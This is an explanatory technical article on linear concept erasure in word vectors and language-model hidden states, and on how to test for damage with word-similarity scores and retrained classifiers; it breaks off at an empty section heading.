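# Testing whether concept erasure has damaged a language model

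## What erasure changes in a model and what counts as damage

Concept erasure edits the vectors inside a neural network to make one attribute of the input, such as a person's gender, unreadable from them. An employer might want it for fairness, to keep a program that screens job applications from taking gender into account. Researchers use it to study models by erasing a concept and observing what the model then does differently. Privacy is another use. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a hospital that shares vectors computed from chest X-rays instead of the images and wants to conceal which patients had a chest tube.

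The edit may remove more than the chosen attribute. In the job application example, erasing gender may also make an applicant's profession harder to predict, because certain professions correlate strongly with gender (Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025, *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*). Anyone who erases a concept therefore has to check what else the edit has harmed. One common check compares the similarity of word vectors with human ratings, such as those for the word pairs in SimLex-999. Another trains a new classifier on the edited vectors and measures its accuracy on a different task. How much either check can detect depends on what happens to the vectors after the edit.

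### From a hidden state to a next-token distribution

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token position, each layer of the model computes a vector of d numbers, the hidden state, from the hidden states of the layer below. After the last layer the model rescales the hidden state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This matrix has one row for every token in the vocabulary, and the product of a row with the hidden state is that token's score, or logit. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all. The outcome is the next-token distribution, the probability the model assigns to every possible next token. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, writes the whole step as

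p(· | x) = softmax(W_u · norm(h_L(x))),

where x is the text so far, h_L(x) is the hidden state of the last layer at the last position, norm is the rescaling and W_u is the unembedding matrix.

Suppose a toy model has hidden states of two numbers, a vocabulary of only "he" and "she", and no rescaling. The row for "he" is (0, 1) and the row for "she" is (0, 0). A hidden state of (1, 2) then gives "he" a logit of 2 and "she" a logit of 0. Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, the model assigns "he" a probability of 7.39/8.39, or about 0.88.

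An edit at the last layer affects these probabilities only through the unembedding matrix. An edit at an earlier layer also passes through all the later layers, whose weights are unchanged.

### Deleting directions

Linear erasure replaces each vector x with r(x) = Px + b, where P is a matrix and b is a fixed vector. In most methods P is a projection, so applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. A projection is defined by its kernel, which contains the directions it deletes, and its range, the subspace in which its outputs lie. Projections with the same kernel can have different ranges. A projection is orthogonal if its range is perpendicular to its kernel, and oblique otherwise.

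*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) gives a two-dimensional example with four equally likely vectors. The first coordinate and the concept to erase are each +1 or −1, independently of each other, and the second coordinate is their sum. In terms of the toy model, the first coordinate could record a gender the text has established ("waiter" or "waitress"), and the concept could be a gender stereotype attached to a profession. The logit for "he" is then the sum of the established gender and the stereotype. One can delete the vertical direction with an orthogonal projection, which sets the second coordinate to zero, or with an oblique projection, which replaces it with a copy of the first coordinate.

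| Hidden state | Fact | Stereotype | P("he") before | After orthogonal projection | P("he") | After oblique projection | P("he") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | +1 | +1 | 0.88 | (1, 0) | 0.50 | (1, 1) | 0.73 |
| (1, 0) | +1 | −1 | 0.50 | (1, 0) | 0.50 | (1, 1) | 0.73 |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | +1 | 0.50 | (−1, 0) | 0.50 | (−1, −1) | 0.27 |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | −1 | 0.12 | (−1, 0) | 0.50 | (−1, −1) | 0.27 |

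Both projections have the vertical axis as their kernel, but the range of one is the horizontal axis and that of the other is the diagonal. Both erase the stereotype completely, because each maps vectors that differ only in the stereotype to the same vector.

In higher dimensions, the usual criterion for successful erasure is linear guardedness. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, required that no linear classifier predict the concept better than always guessing the most frequent label. Belrose and colleagues use a broader definition, which requires that, under any convex loss, no linear predictor achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. They prove that this condition holds exactly when every class of the concept has the same mean vector, which is equivalent to zero covariance between the edited vector and the concept. Equal means are sufficient because,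 under a convex loss, a linear predictor does at least as well on average when every vector is replaced with the mean of its class. If those means are identical, the predictor gives the same output for every class and can't do better than a constant guess.

For an affine edit, the criterion becomes PΣ = 0, where Σ is the matrix of covariances between the original vector's coordinates and the concept, so the kernel of P must contain every column of Σ. In the example, the first coordinate has zero covariance with the stereotype and the second has a covariance of 1, so the kernel must contain the direction (0, 1).

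He and colleagues note that linear guardedness holds on the data used to fit the eraser but does not automatically carry over to new data, and that nonlinear classifiers may still recover the concept. Both limits appear in practice. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, fitted erasers on hidden states from three language models to remove traits such as sycophancy, then trained new linear classifiers and tested them on questions held out from the fitting. LEACE lowered the classifiers' average balanced accuracy from 0.893 to 0.663, still well above chance (0.5).

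A more basic weakness of the criterion is that it places no limit on what else the edit may delete. If P is zero everywhere, every vector becomes the same vector, and no classifier can predict anything from it. Every concept is then perfectly guarded, but the model is useless. Because an edit can get a good erasure score while destroying the model, damage needs a separate test.

### Five erasers

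Designers of erasers avoid this trivial solution by adding a rule about what to keep. Five methods recur in the literature.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP; Ravfogel et al., 2020) trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, removes the directions it uses, and repeats until new classifiers fail. Each removal is an orthogonal projection, which moves a vector to the nearest point in the remaining subspace. On GloVe, a set of pretrained word vectors, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still predicted it with 85.0% accuracy.

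*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) introduces R-LACE, which sets up a game between a linear predictor of the concept and an orthogonal projection that can delete only a fixed number of directions. To limit the damage, the user should choose the smallest number that keeps the predictor from recovering the concept. The paper also proves that INLP can delete more directions than necessary, at least for linear regression.

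Spectral attribute removal (SAL) uses covariances and needs no trained classifier. *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) applies a singular value decomposition to the matrix Σ to rank directions by how strongly they covary with the concept. SAL deletes the highest-ranked directions and leaves everything orthogonal to them unchanged. In the example above, SAL would produce the orthogonal projection.

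LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) deletes the same directions as SAL when SAL removes every direction that covaries with the concept, but its range is chosen to give the smallest mean squared change to the vectors among all affine edits that achieve linear guardedness. The procedure centres the vectors and rescales them so that their coordinates are uncorrelated with equal variance. It then isolates the part that covaries with the concept, reverses the rescaling on that part and subtracts it from the original vector. The result is generally an oblique projection, and in the example it is the one that copies the first coordinate into the second. LEACE also removes far fewer dimensions than INLP. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech labels from the language model BERT, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and LEACE removed 17.

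SPLINCE, a method by Holsteg and colleagues (spelled SPLICE in one version of their paper), again deletes the directions that covary with the concept. The user also names a task to protect, and the range must exactly preserve the covariance between the vectors and the task's labels. Within that constraint, the method minimises the change to the vectors. SPLINCE may therefore distort the vectors more than LEACE does, and Holsteg and colleagues report that it sometimes fails in a model's middle layers.

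### Three meanings of damage

SAL, LEACE and SPLINCE can delete the same directions and still produce different vectors. Which method does the least damage depends on what "damage" means, and researchers use the word in at least three senses.

The simplest sense of damage is geometric, meaning that the edit has changed distances. In the example, the mean squared distance between original and edited vectors is 2 for the orthogonal projection and 1 for the oblique one. Distances between pairs of vectors change too, since (1, 2) and (1, 0) were two units apart and now coincide. These changes matter in themselves when an application compares vectors directly, for instance to find a word's nearest neighbours. In other applications, distance is a stand-in for something else. Belrose and colleagues, for example, minimise the distance between original and edited vectors so that the edit preserves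 as much useful information as possible.

For a small change δ to a hidden state, Bell gives the shift in the next-token distribution as approximately ½ δᵀFδ nats of KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The matrix F records how sensitive the distribution is to a change in each direction, so two edits of equal length can have very different effects. Erasure is often too large an edit for this formula, and Bell's experiments suggest that intuition is a poor guide to such edits. He estimated the 128 directions to which the loss was most sensitive at the middle layer of several models. In the language model Mistral-7B, deleting those directions raised the loss by only 0.06 nats, whereas keeping them and deleting everything else raised it by several nats. In the older GPT-2 models, deleting the 128 directions raised the loss more than deleting everything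 else. The estimates for the larger models came from only 200 texts and differed between the two halves of the data, so the particular directions deserve little weight. The reversal between models is still a reason to measure the effect of a deletion on each model instead of inferring it from geometry.

A second sense of damage is lost information, which means that a new classifier can no longer learn something from the edited vectors that it could have learned from the originals. The usual test is a retrained classifier, which is trained from scratch on the edited vectors to predict the labels of a control task other than the erased concept. In the example, both projections preserve the information about gender, because the first coordinate still encodes it exactly.

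An edit can move a model's vectors a long way without removing any information from them. Suppose an edit doubles every vector's distance from some central point. Every vector away from that point moves, but a new linear classifier can give the same answers as before by halving its weights and adjusting its constant term. Razdan and Balamurugan show that a new linear classifier can likewise reproduce the old answers after any invertible affine edit. They tested a filter that shrinks some directions without deleting any, and newly trained classifiers had the same average balanced accuracy, 0.893, with and without it. They add that this preservation alone is not evidence about generated behavior.

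The third sense is behaviour. A frozen reader is anything fitted to the original vectors and left unchanged after the edit, such as an old classifier, the later layers of a language model or its unembedding matrix. In the example, the frozen row for "he" uses only the second coordinate. After the orthogonal projection that coordinate is always zero, so the model gives "he" a probability of 0.50 even when the text has established that the person is a waitress. The fact is still present in the vector, but the model no longer uses it. After the oblique projection the probability is 0.73 or 0.27, depending on the fact and no longer on the stereotype. The edit is meant to change some behaviour, so only unintended changes count as damage.

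Real models show the same separation. In another experiment, Razdan and Balamurugan steered three language models with two edits that differed only in whether they included the filter. Both edits are invertible, so an unrestricted linear classifier could recover the same information after either. Still, with matched prompts and random seeds, 285 of 480 pairs of responses differed in wording. The average scores for the traits under study showed no consistent difference, so the experiment shows that the output changed but not that its quality fell.

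The purpose of the erasure determines which sense of damage should take priority. The hospital in the study by He and colleagues releases vectors to outside parties, who train their own small models to detect a collapsed lung. Because no frozen reader is involved, the relevant damage is lost information. Holsteg and colleagues prove that if the new classifier is linear and trained without regularisation (a common penalty on large weights), its predictions depend only on the kernel, so the choice of range matters little.

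Putting edited vectors back into a model without retraining it can damage the model. In their work on INLP, Ravfogel and colleagues observed that the projection may harm the performance of the network's existing last layer, so they retrained that layer on the edited vectors. Shao and colleagues likewise warn that a classifier may perform poorly on edited vectors if it is not retrained. Retraining is rarely practical for a language model because, as Holsteg and colleagues point out, retraining the last layer typically takes more computing power or data than is available. The unembedding matrix therefore stays the same, and the damage that counts is the unintended change in the next-token distribution.

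## The word-similarity test: how to run it, what it has shown and what it misses

The word-similarity test is used to check whether erasure has damaged the geometry of a model's word vectors. It uses word pairs that people have rated for similarity. In a good set of vectors, the words in a highly rated pair should be closer together than those in a low-rated pair. If the vectors match the ratings about as well after erasure as before, researchers usually take this as a sign that the erasure has left word meanings intact.

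### What the ratings measure

Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (*SimLex-999*, 2014) collected ratings for 666 noun pairs, 222 verb pairs and 111 adjective pairs. They took 900 of the pairs from a free-association database, built by asking people to read a cue word and write down the first related word that came to mind. They made the other 99 by randomly recombining words from those pairs, keeping only combinations with no recorded association. Within each part of speech, they balanced concrete and abstract words.

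Hill and colleagues designed the list to separate similarity from relatedness. Coffee and cups, for example, are closely related but not similar, because one is a drink and the other is a container. They showed raters synonyms such as "cup" and "mug", then near-synonyms such as "alligator" and "crocodile", and then explained that "car" and "tyre" are related without being very similar. They gave no formal definition and asked raters to use their intuition. Each of 500 people recruited online rated 119 pairs by moving a slider from 0 to 6. Hill and colleagues dropped 99 raters whose answers differed too much from the others' or who failed a comprehension question, which left at least 36 ratings for every pair. The published averages use a scale that runs to 10. "Vanish" and "disappear" score 9.80, while "shrink" and "grow" score 0.23.

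An older list, WordSim-353, mixes similarity with relatedness. Its raters were asked to score similarity, but on a scale from "totally unrelated" to "very closely related", and were told to treat opposites as similar. They rated "coffee" and "cup" 6.8, higher than "car" and "train". When Hill and colleagues had 100 new people rate the same pairs under the SimLex instructions, the mean rating fell from 5.91 to 4.07. Other researchers had already divided WordSim-353 into a similarity subset and a relatedness subset. The new ratings correlated with the old ones at 0.73 on the similarity subset and at only 0.38 on the relatedness subset.

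Whether an eraser appears to have damaged a model can depend on the word list. Word vectors come from statistics about which words occur together, so they tend to overrate the similarity of associated pairs like "coffee" and "cup". Hill and colleagues checked three neural models on the 333 most strongly associated SimLex pairs, and all three did worse there than on the full list. An eraser that removed topic information might therefore raise the SimLex score and lower the score on a relatedness list. Running both lists would reveal this.

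Agreement between raters also sets a rough ceiling for a model's score. The average correlation between two SimLex raters was 0.67, compared with 0.61 for WordSim-353 by the same method. A model can exceed this figure because it is compared with the average of many raters, which cancels out differences between individuals. Word vectors start well below the ceiling on SimLex-999. The models in the original paper scored between 0.098 and 0.414, and the GloVe vectors in the erasure studies below start at around 0.4. At that score, the vectors' ranking of the pairs shares only about 16% of its variance (0.4²) with the human ranking. The rest of the ranking depends on other properties of the words, and an edit could reshuffle much of it without lowering the score.

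### Running the test

The test measures the similarity of two vectors by their cosine,

cos(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖),

which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Spearman's correlation, ρ, then compares the ranking of the pairs by cosine with their ranking by human rating. For n pairs without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

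where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. A full run has six steps:

1. Choose the word vectors, and drop every pair that contains a word without a vector. Record how many pairs remain.
2. Compute the cosine of each remaining pair from the original vectors.
3. Compute ρ between these cosines and the human ratings.
4. Apply the complete edit, Px + b, to every vector and repeat steps 2 and 3 on the same pairs.
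5. Compute a confidence interval for the difference between the two scores.
6. Repeat the procedure with a random-erasure control, which deletes the same number of randomly chosen directions.

The fixed vector b belongs in step 4 because adding the same vector to every word changes the cosines.

The following table uses five word pairs to illustrate the arithmetic. The ratings are from SimLex-999, but the cosines are invented.

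| Pair | Human rating | Rank | Cosine before | Rank | Cosine after | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| student, pupil | 9.40 | 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 |
| attention, awareness | 8.73 | 2 | 0.55 | 3 | 0.57 | 2 |
| win, dominate | 5.68 | 3 | 0.35 | 5 | 0.34 | 5 |
| leave, enter | 1.38 | 4 | 0.58 | 2 | 0.56 | 3 |
| smart, dumb | 0.60 | 5 | 0.48 | 4 | 0.47 | 4 |

Before the edit, the rank differences are 0, 1, 2, 2 and 1. Their squares add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/120 = 0.50. After the edit, the squares add up to 6, and ρ rises to 0.70. No cosine has moved by more than 0.02, but two word pairs have swapped places in the ranking. Halving every cosine would be a much larger change, but it would leave the ranking, and therefore ρ, the same.

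Some researchers use Pearson's correlation, which is computed from the cosines and ratings themselves instead of their ranks. In the example it rises from 0.23 to 0.29. The two coefficients can differ widely on the same data, so a Pearson score from one paper can't be compared with a Spearman score from another.

### Which vectors to use for a language model

GloVe stores exactly one vector per word. A language model offers at least three candidates, and they test different things.

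The first candidate is the input embedding, the vector that the model looks up for each token before the first layer. Erasers usually act on the hidden states of a later layer, which leaves the input embeddings unchanged, so the score can't change even if the edit damages the model. One could apply the eraser to the input embeddings, but its directions come from a different layer, so the score would reflect an operation that never happens in the model.

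The rows of the unembedding matrix are informative when the edit comes directly before that matrix. If a token's row is w, its logit after the edit is

w·(Px + b) = (Pᵀw)·x + w·b.

Editing the hidden state therefore has the same effect as replacing each row w with Pᵀw and adding a constant to each logit. The test should compare the cosines between the original rows with those between the rows Pᵀw. Pᵀ equals P for an orthogonal projection, but LEACE generally produces an oblique one, and multiplying the rows by P would then test the wrong edit. Even in models that use the same matrix for input embeddings and unembedding, an edit just before the output affects only the unembedding.

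The third option is to feed the model one word at a time and record the hidden state at the edited layer. This scores the vectors that the eraser changes. If the tokeniser splits a word into several tokens, the usual choices are the average over the tokens or the hidden state of the last token, by which point a left-to-right model has processed the whole word. A space before the word or a marker at the start of the text can alter the vector, so both runs need the same format. Language models seldom process a single word on its own, so an eraser fitted on running text may behave differently on these inputs. Averaging a word's hidden states over many sentences avoids this problem but merges the word's different senses into one vector.

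### Scores after erasure

The published scores below all come from GloVe vectors, and the erased concept is always gender. The scores therefore provide no direct evidence about the hidden states of a language model.

Ravfogel and colleagues scored their INLP vectors on SimLex-999, both subsets of WordSim-353 and MTurk-771, another list of rated word pairs. Their later R-LACE paper used only SimLex-999, as did *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022). Its nonlinear method maps the vectors into a higher-dimensional space, erases gender there and trains a neural network to reproduce the result in the original space.

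Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, used WordSim-353 to compare several erasers. Two of them, FaRM and KRaM, train neural networks that spread out the vectors within each gender class. Saillenfest and Lemberger ran each of these alone and after LEACE. They kept only the 196 of the 353 pairs that had a similarity rating and whose words were among the 150,000 most frequent in GloVe. Their score before erasure, 0.70, is close to the 0.695 that the INLP paper gives for the similarity subset, which suggests that the two sets of pairs are mostly the same.

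| Eraser | Word list | Correlation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, 35 rounds | SimLex-999 | Spearman | 0.373 | 0.489 |
| INLP, 35 rounds | WordSim-353, similarity | Spearman | 0.695 | 0.799 |
| INLP, 35 rounds | WordSim-353, relatedness | Spearman | 0.599 | 0.698 |
| INLP, 35 rounds | MTurk-771 | Spearman | 0.684 | 0.728 |
| INLP, 1 round | SimLex-999 | Pearson | 0.399 | 0.395 |
| R-LACE, 1 direction | SimLex-999 | Pearson | 0.399 | 0.392 |
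| Kernelized erasure | SimLex-999 | not specified | 0.400 | 0.387–0.396 |
| LEACE | WordSim-353, 196 pairs | Spearman | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| FaRM | WordSim-353, 196 pairs | Spearman | 0.70 | 0.56–0.57 |
| KRaM | WordSim-353, 196 pairs | Spearman | 0.70 | 0.56–0.58 |

After INLP, the scores rose by 0.044 to 0.116 on all four lists, although a projection can only remove information. Ravfogel and colleagues call the difference surprising. They suggest, but did not test, that many word vectors contain a large gender component unrelated to human judgements of similarity, so deleting it brings the cosines closer to the ratings.

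The later R-LACE results cast doubt on the idea that the linear gender component had been holding the score down. R-LACE found a single direction whose removal reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender to almost 50%. Deleting that direction should therefore have raised the score, but the score fell slightly. One round of INLP didn't raise it either. The R-LACE paper describes its finding of no significant influence as similar to the INLP result, even though the INLP paper had reported a major improvement. The difference between Pearson and Spearman complicates the comparison, but the improvement most plausibly came from the many directions that INLP deleted in later rounds. These directions helped to predict which words were "male" or "female" in the training data, but they may have encoded something else that correlates with those labels, such as how common a word is or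 what kind of website it comes from.

The idea that INLP mainly removed topical association fits the data poorly. That would have raised the SimLex score and lowered the relatedness score, but both rose by about 0.1. A random-erasure control would show whether the gain depends on the particular directions that INLP chose.

The scores barely moved for R-LACE, the kernelized method and LEACE, but they fell by 0.12 to 0.14 for FaRM and KRaM, the clearest sign of damage in the table. Counting dimensions would not have revealed this damage, since FaRM's edited vectors still spanned 295 of the original 300 dimensions and KRaM's spanned 289. These figures depend on the implementation. Saillenfest and Lemberger quote a score of 0.48 for KRaM from earlier work, 0.10 lower than in their own run.

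### Words and contexts outside the list

SimLex-999 contains at most 1,998 different words, or about 1.3% of the 150,000-word GloVe vocabulary used in the INLP experiment. Hill and colleagues excluded words with a capital letter and expressions of more than one word. They also limited the list to nouns, verbs and adjectives, so it has no pronouns, prepositions, conjunctions or articles.

These gaps matter a great deal when the erased concept is gender, because names and pronouns carry so much of the information about it. Ravfogel and colleagues listed the nearest neighbours of a sample of first names before and after INLP. The neighbours of "emma" changed from "emily", "lucy" and "sarah" to "grint", "frain" and "watson". The closest neighbour of "robert" changed from "richard" to "pattinson", and that of "sophia" changed from "anna" to "hagia". Some of this change is expected from a successful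 erasure, since the first names are no longer grouped by shared gender. But a program that uses nearest neighbours to recognise first names would now work less well, even though the SimLex score rose by 0.116 in the same experiment. The neighbours of 40 randomly chosen words changed little. It is therefore useful to supplement the test by inspecting the neighbours of words closely tied to the erased concept, alongside those of a random sample.

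The list also omits context, since raters saw each pair without a sentence around it. Hill and colleagues argue that the other word in the pair usually settles the meaning of an ambiguous one, as "student" does for "pupil". In a language model, though, the hidden state for "pupil" differs between a sentence about eyesight and one about a school. An edit could make these two states harder to tell apart, and the score for "student" and "pupil" would not reflect this.

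Similarity ratings also don't cover everything that a word vector may need to encode. Whether a word starts with a vowel sound doesn't affect its similarity in meaning to other words, but a language model needs this information to choose between "a" and "an". Deleting it could leave the SimLex score unchanged or even improve it.

### Sampling error

A score based on 999 pairs only estimates how well the vectors would match human ratings on all the pairs that could have been listed. For a score of 0.40, the usual approximation for a correlation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.35 to 0.45. For a score of 0.70 on 196 pairs, the interval is about 0.62 to 0.77.

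Comparing two such intervals would make the test seem less sensitive to a change than it is. The scores before and after erasure come from the same pairs, so most of the luck in the choice of pairs affects both. A paired bootstrap accounts for this. It draws 999 pairs at random from the list, with replacement, computes both scores on that sample and records the difference. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded differences form the confidence interval for the change.

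The comparison is less precise the more the edit has changed the cosines. If the cosines before and after correlate at 0.98, the standard error of the difference between two SimLex scores near 0.40 is about 0.006, so a drop of 0.007, such as the one after R-LACE, could easily be chance. If they correlate at only 0.80, the standard error is about 0.02, which is still far too small to explain the rise of 0.116 after INLP. These calculations treat the word pairs as independent, which is slightly optimistic because Hill and colleagues built the 99 unassociated pairs from words already used elsewhere in the list.

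It's also a mistake to treat a statistically insignificant difference as proof that no damage occurred. If the bootstrap interval runs from −0.05 to +0.03, the data are compatible with no change, but also with a loss of 0.05. It's better to decide in advance how large a loss would be acceptable, say 0.02, and to pass the vectors only if the entire interval lies above −0.02.

### Changes that leave cosines alone

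Some edits change every vector without changing any cosines. If Q is a rotation matrix, then (Qx)·(Qy) = x·y and the vectors keep their lengths, so their cosines stay the same. Multiplying each vector by a positive number also leaves the cosines unchanged, even if the number differs from word to word. An edit could therefore rotate the whole space or make every vector ten times as long and still get a perfect result, although a language model's later layers would then compute something quite different. Projections do not rotate the space in this way, but an eraser that passes vectors through a neural network, as FaRM and KRaM do, could.

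Another problem arises when a few coordinates are much larger than all the others. Suppose each word vector consists of one large coordinate and an ordinary part of length 1 that encodes the word's meaning. If two words have the same large coordinate a and the cosine between their ordinary parts is m, the cosine of the full vectors is

(a² + m) / (a² + 1).

For example, a pair of similar words with a = 5 and m = 0.7 has a cosine of 25.7/26, or 0.988, while a pair of unrelated words with a = 10 and m = 0 has a cosine of 100/101, or 0.990. The test ranks the unrelated words as more similar because the large coordinate dominates the cosine.

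With vectors like these, an eraser could damage most of the ordinary part while hardly changing the score. An eraser that happened to delete the large coordinate would improve the score, because the cosines would then reflect the words' meanings. This might also explain the INLP result, if the later rounds deleted directions that made up much of the vectors' length. One should therefore compare the sizes of the coordinates before running the test. If a few dominate, it is worth doing a second run with each coordinate standardised to zero mean and equal variance. The means and variances should come from the original vectors so that both runs use the same scale.

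### Dilution

Even when no coordinate dominates, deleting one direction out of hundreds has little effect on a cosine. The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Let x and y be vectors of length 1 with cosine c, and let u be a vector of length 1 in the direction to delete. The components of x and y in that direction are x_u = x·u and y_u = y·u. An orthogonal projection replaces x with x − x_u u and y with y − y_u u. The dot product of the new vectors is

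c − x_u y_u − x_u y_u + x_u y_u = c − x_u y_u,

and their squared lengths are 1 − x_u² and 1 − y_u². The new cosine is therefore

cos′ = (c − x_u y_u) / √((1 − x_u²)(1 − y_u²)).

If c = 0.50 and both components are 0.1, the result is 0.49/0.99, or 0.495. Most components are smaller than that. The squared components of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so with 300 dimensions they average 1/300, and a typical component is about 0.058. Removing two such components with the same sign reduces the cosine from 0.50 to 0.498. For hidden states with 4,096 dimensions, the change is about 0.0001.

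But the deleted direction may have been the only place where the vectors encoded some fact. Suppose every plural noun has a component of +0.01 along that direction and every singular noun has −0.01. The component separates the two groups perfectly but contributes almost nothing to any cosine, so the projection erases the distinction while barely changing the word-similarity score.

A single pair's cosine can change a lot if its components are large. With c = 0.50, x_u = 0.5 and y_u = −0.5, the new cosine is 0.75/0.75, or 1. Two words that differed mainly in gender, such as "waiter" and "waitress", could become indistinguishable in this way. But moving one pair from the middle of a list of 999 to the top would lower ρ by only 0.0015 if the two rankings otherwise agreed perfectly.

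When an edit deletes several perpendicular directions, the single terms in the formula become sums over those directions. If the directions have no particular relation to the vectors, deleting a fraction p of all dimensions reduces the dot product and the squared lengths by about that fraction, so the cosine becomes about (c − pc)/(1 − p) = c. A random-erasure control can therefore remove a good deal of information and still get nearly the original score. If an eraser does no worse than the control, it has not distorted the cosines unusually, but both edits may have destroyed information that the test can't detect.

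Ravfogel and colleagues prove a related result about distances and offer it as evidence that INLP does minimal damage to the space. Deleting one direction changes the distance between two vectors by at most the difference between their components in that direction. Two equally masculine words, for example, stay the same distance apart. The bound is correct, but it covers only the distance between the words, which is unchanged even though both have lost their masculine component.

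### When the score does fall

The best evidence on severe damage comes from LEOPARD, Saillenfest and Lemberger's own eraser. It learns an orthogonal projection that makes the distributions of male, female and neutral words as similar as possible, and the user chooses how many of the 300 dimensions to keep. In a second, "cascaded" version, an orthogonal form of LEACE first removes the linear gender signal.

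| Dimensions kept | WordSim-353 score, standard | WordSim-353 score, cascaded |
|---|---|---|
| 300 (original) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 275 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 200 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 150 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| 25 | 0.24 | 0.49 |

The standard version loses about two thirds of its score when only 25 dimensions remain. Saillenfest and Lemberger chose orthogonal projections because, they said, these ensure "strict preservation of the local structure" of the vectors. But an orthogonal projection preserves the difference between two word vectors only if that difference lies within the retained subspace, and the falling scores show how much lies outside it.

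The cascaded column illustrates dilution. With 200 of the 300 dimensions gone, the score is 0.64, only 0.06 below the original, and anyone who looked only at that score could easily miss the loss of two thirds of the space. The standard version scores 0.48 at the same rank, so the result depends heavily on which dimensions the eraser deletes as well as on how many.

Other geometric measures do not always agree with the word-similarity score. Saillenfest and Lemberger also calculated what share of each word's neighbours stayed the same, counting the nearest half of their dataset as neighbours. On this measure, the standard version with 75 dimensions and the cascaded version with 125 were almost equal, at 0.75 and 0.76, but their WordSim scores were 0.45 and 0.64. The neighbour measure is coarse because it counts half of all words as neighbours, whereas the WordSim score depends on the exact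 cosines of 196 pairs, so it is safer to report both.

The test also detects a trivial eraser that maps every word to the same vector. All cosines are then equal, so the word pairs can't be ranked and ρ is undefined. In less extreme cases, a large fall in the score is good evidence that the edit has distorted the geometry of the word vectors. This distortion directly harms an automatic thesaurus that ranks words by their cosines, because it will now suggest worse synonyms.

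## The retrained-classifier test: how to run it and read the result

Unlike the word-similarity test, which examines geometry, the retrained-classifier test checks for lost information. It also works directly on hidden states computed from ordinary text. The tester trains one classifier on the original vectors and another on the edited vectors, both for the same control task, and compares their accuracy on held-out examples. If the accuracies are about equal, a new classifier of that type can still learn the task from the edited vectors.

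### Running the test on biographies

Several erasure studies run this test on the dataset from *Bias in Bios*, for which De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 short biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched for lines that begin with a name followed by a phrase such as "is a nurse", kept the 28 most frequent occupations and inferred each person's gender from the pronouns. Each biography's first sentence supplies the occupation label, which a classifier has to predict from the rest of the text. In an erasure experiment, gender is the concept to erase and predicting occupation is the control task.

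The full procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a control task that matters for the application and has labels for the same examples.
2. Split the examples into training, validation and test parts. De-Arteaga and colleagues used 65%, 10% and 25%, and kept these proportions within every occupation so that even the 1,406 rappers appear in all three.
3. Compute the original vectors and fit the eraser on the training part only.
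4. Apply the finished edit to all three parts without refitting it.
5. Train a new classifier on the original training vectors and another of the same type on the edited ones. Use the validation part to tune each separately.
6. Measure both accuracies on the test part, and compare them with each other and with the majority baseline, the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.
7. Train a further classifier to predict the erased concept from the edited vectors.
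8. Repeat the run with other random seeds and with a random-erasure control.

Step 3 matters because an eraser also picks up chance correlations in the examples used to fit it. If those examples include the test examples, the erasure will look more complete than it would on new data, and the damage may also differ from the damage on new data.

The majority baseline shows how much accuracy there is to lose. If 95% of examples share one label and the original classifier is 97% accurate, destroying every vector would lower accuracy by only two points, which might look like light damage. In *Bias in Bios*, professors are the largest group, with 118,400 biographies, so the baseline is about 29.8%.

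### Profession accuracy after gender erasure

In a study of kernelized erasure, Ravfogel and colleagues represented each biography by BERT's vector for the [CLS] token at the start of the text. They erased gender with a Gaussian kernel and trained a new linear classifier to predict profession. It was 74.19% accurate, compared with 76.93% for a classifier trained on the original vectors. The new classifier kept about 94% of the original's advantage over always guessing the most common profession (44.4 of 47.1 points).

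The paper infers that profession information is "largely orthogonal" to the erased gender information. The scores support only the weaker claim that a linear classifier can still predict profession about as well as before. When Ravfogel and colleagues applied the same method to GloVe vectors, a small neural network could still predict gender with 97% accuracy. If much of the gender information also survived in the BERT vectors, the small loss in profession accuracy is weak evidence of how much damage a complete erasure would do, which is why the test includes step 7.

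Overall accuracy also gives little weight to rare professions. Rappers make up about 0.35% of the biographies, so a classifier that got all of them wrong would lose at most about a third of a percentage point. Averaging the accuracies of the professions with equal weight would reveal such a loss.

In the earlier paper on INLP, Ravfogel and colleagues ran the test on three kinds of vectors, including a bag of words, which records the words in a biography, and the sum of those words' FastText vectors.

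| Vectors | Eraser | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Kernelized erasure | 76.9% | 74.2% |
| BERT | INLP, 300 classifiers | 80.9% | 75.2% |
| FastText | INLP, 150 classifiers | 78.1% | 73.0% |
| Bag of words | INLP, 100 classifiers | 78.2% | 80.1% |

The two BERT experiments start with accuracies four points apart, although both use the same dataset and the same kind of vector. Details such as the choice of classifier evidently matter, so comparing erasers by their final accuracies in different papers can be misleading. The change in accuracy within each experiment is a better guide.

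The bag-of-words score rose by 1.9 points, even though a projection can't add information. INLP probably deleted some features that the original classifier had overfitted to. Accuracy measures what a particular classifier learned from a limited number of examples, not how much information the vectors contain.

### Comparing erasers at equal damage

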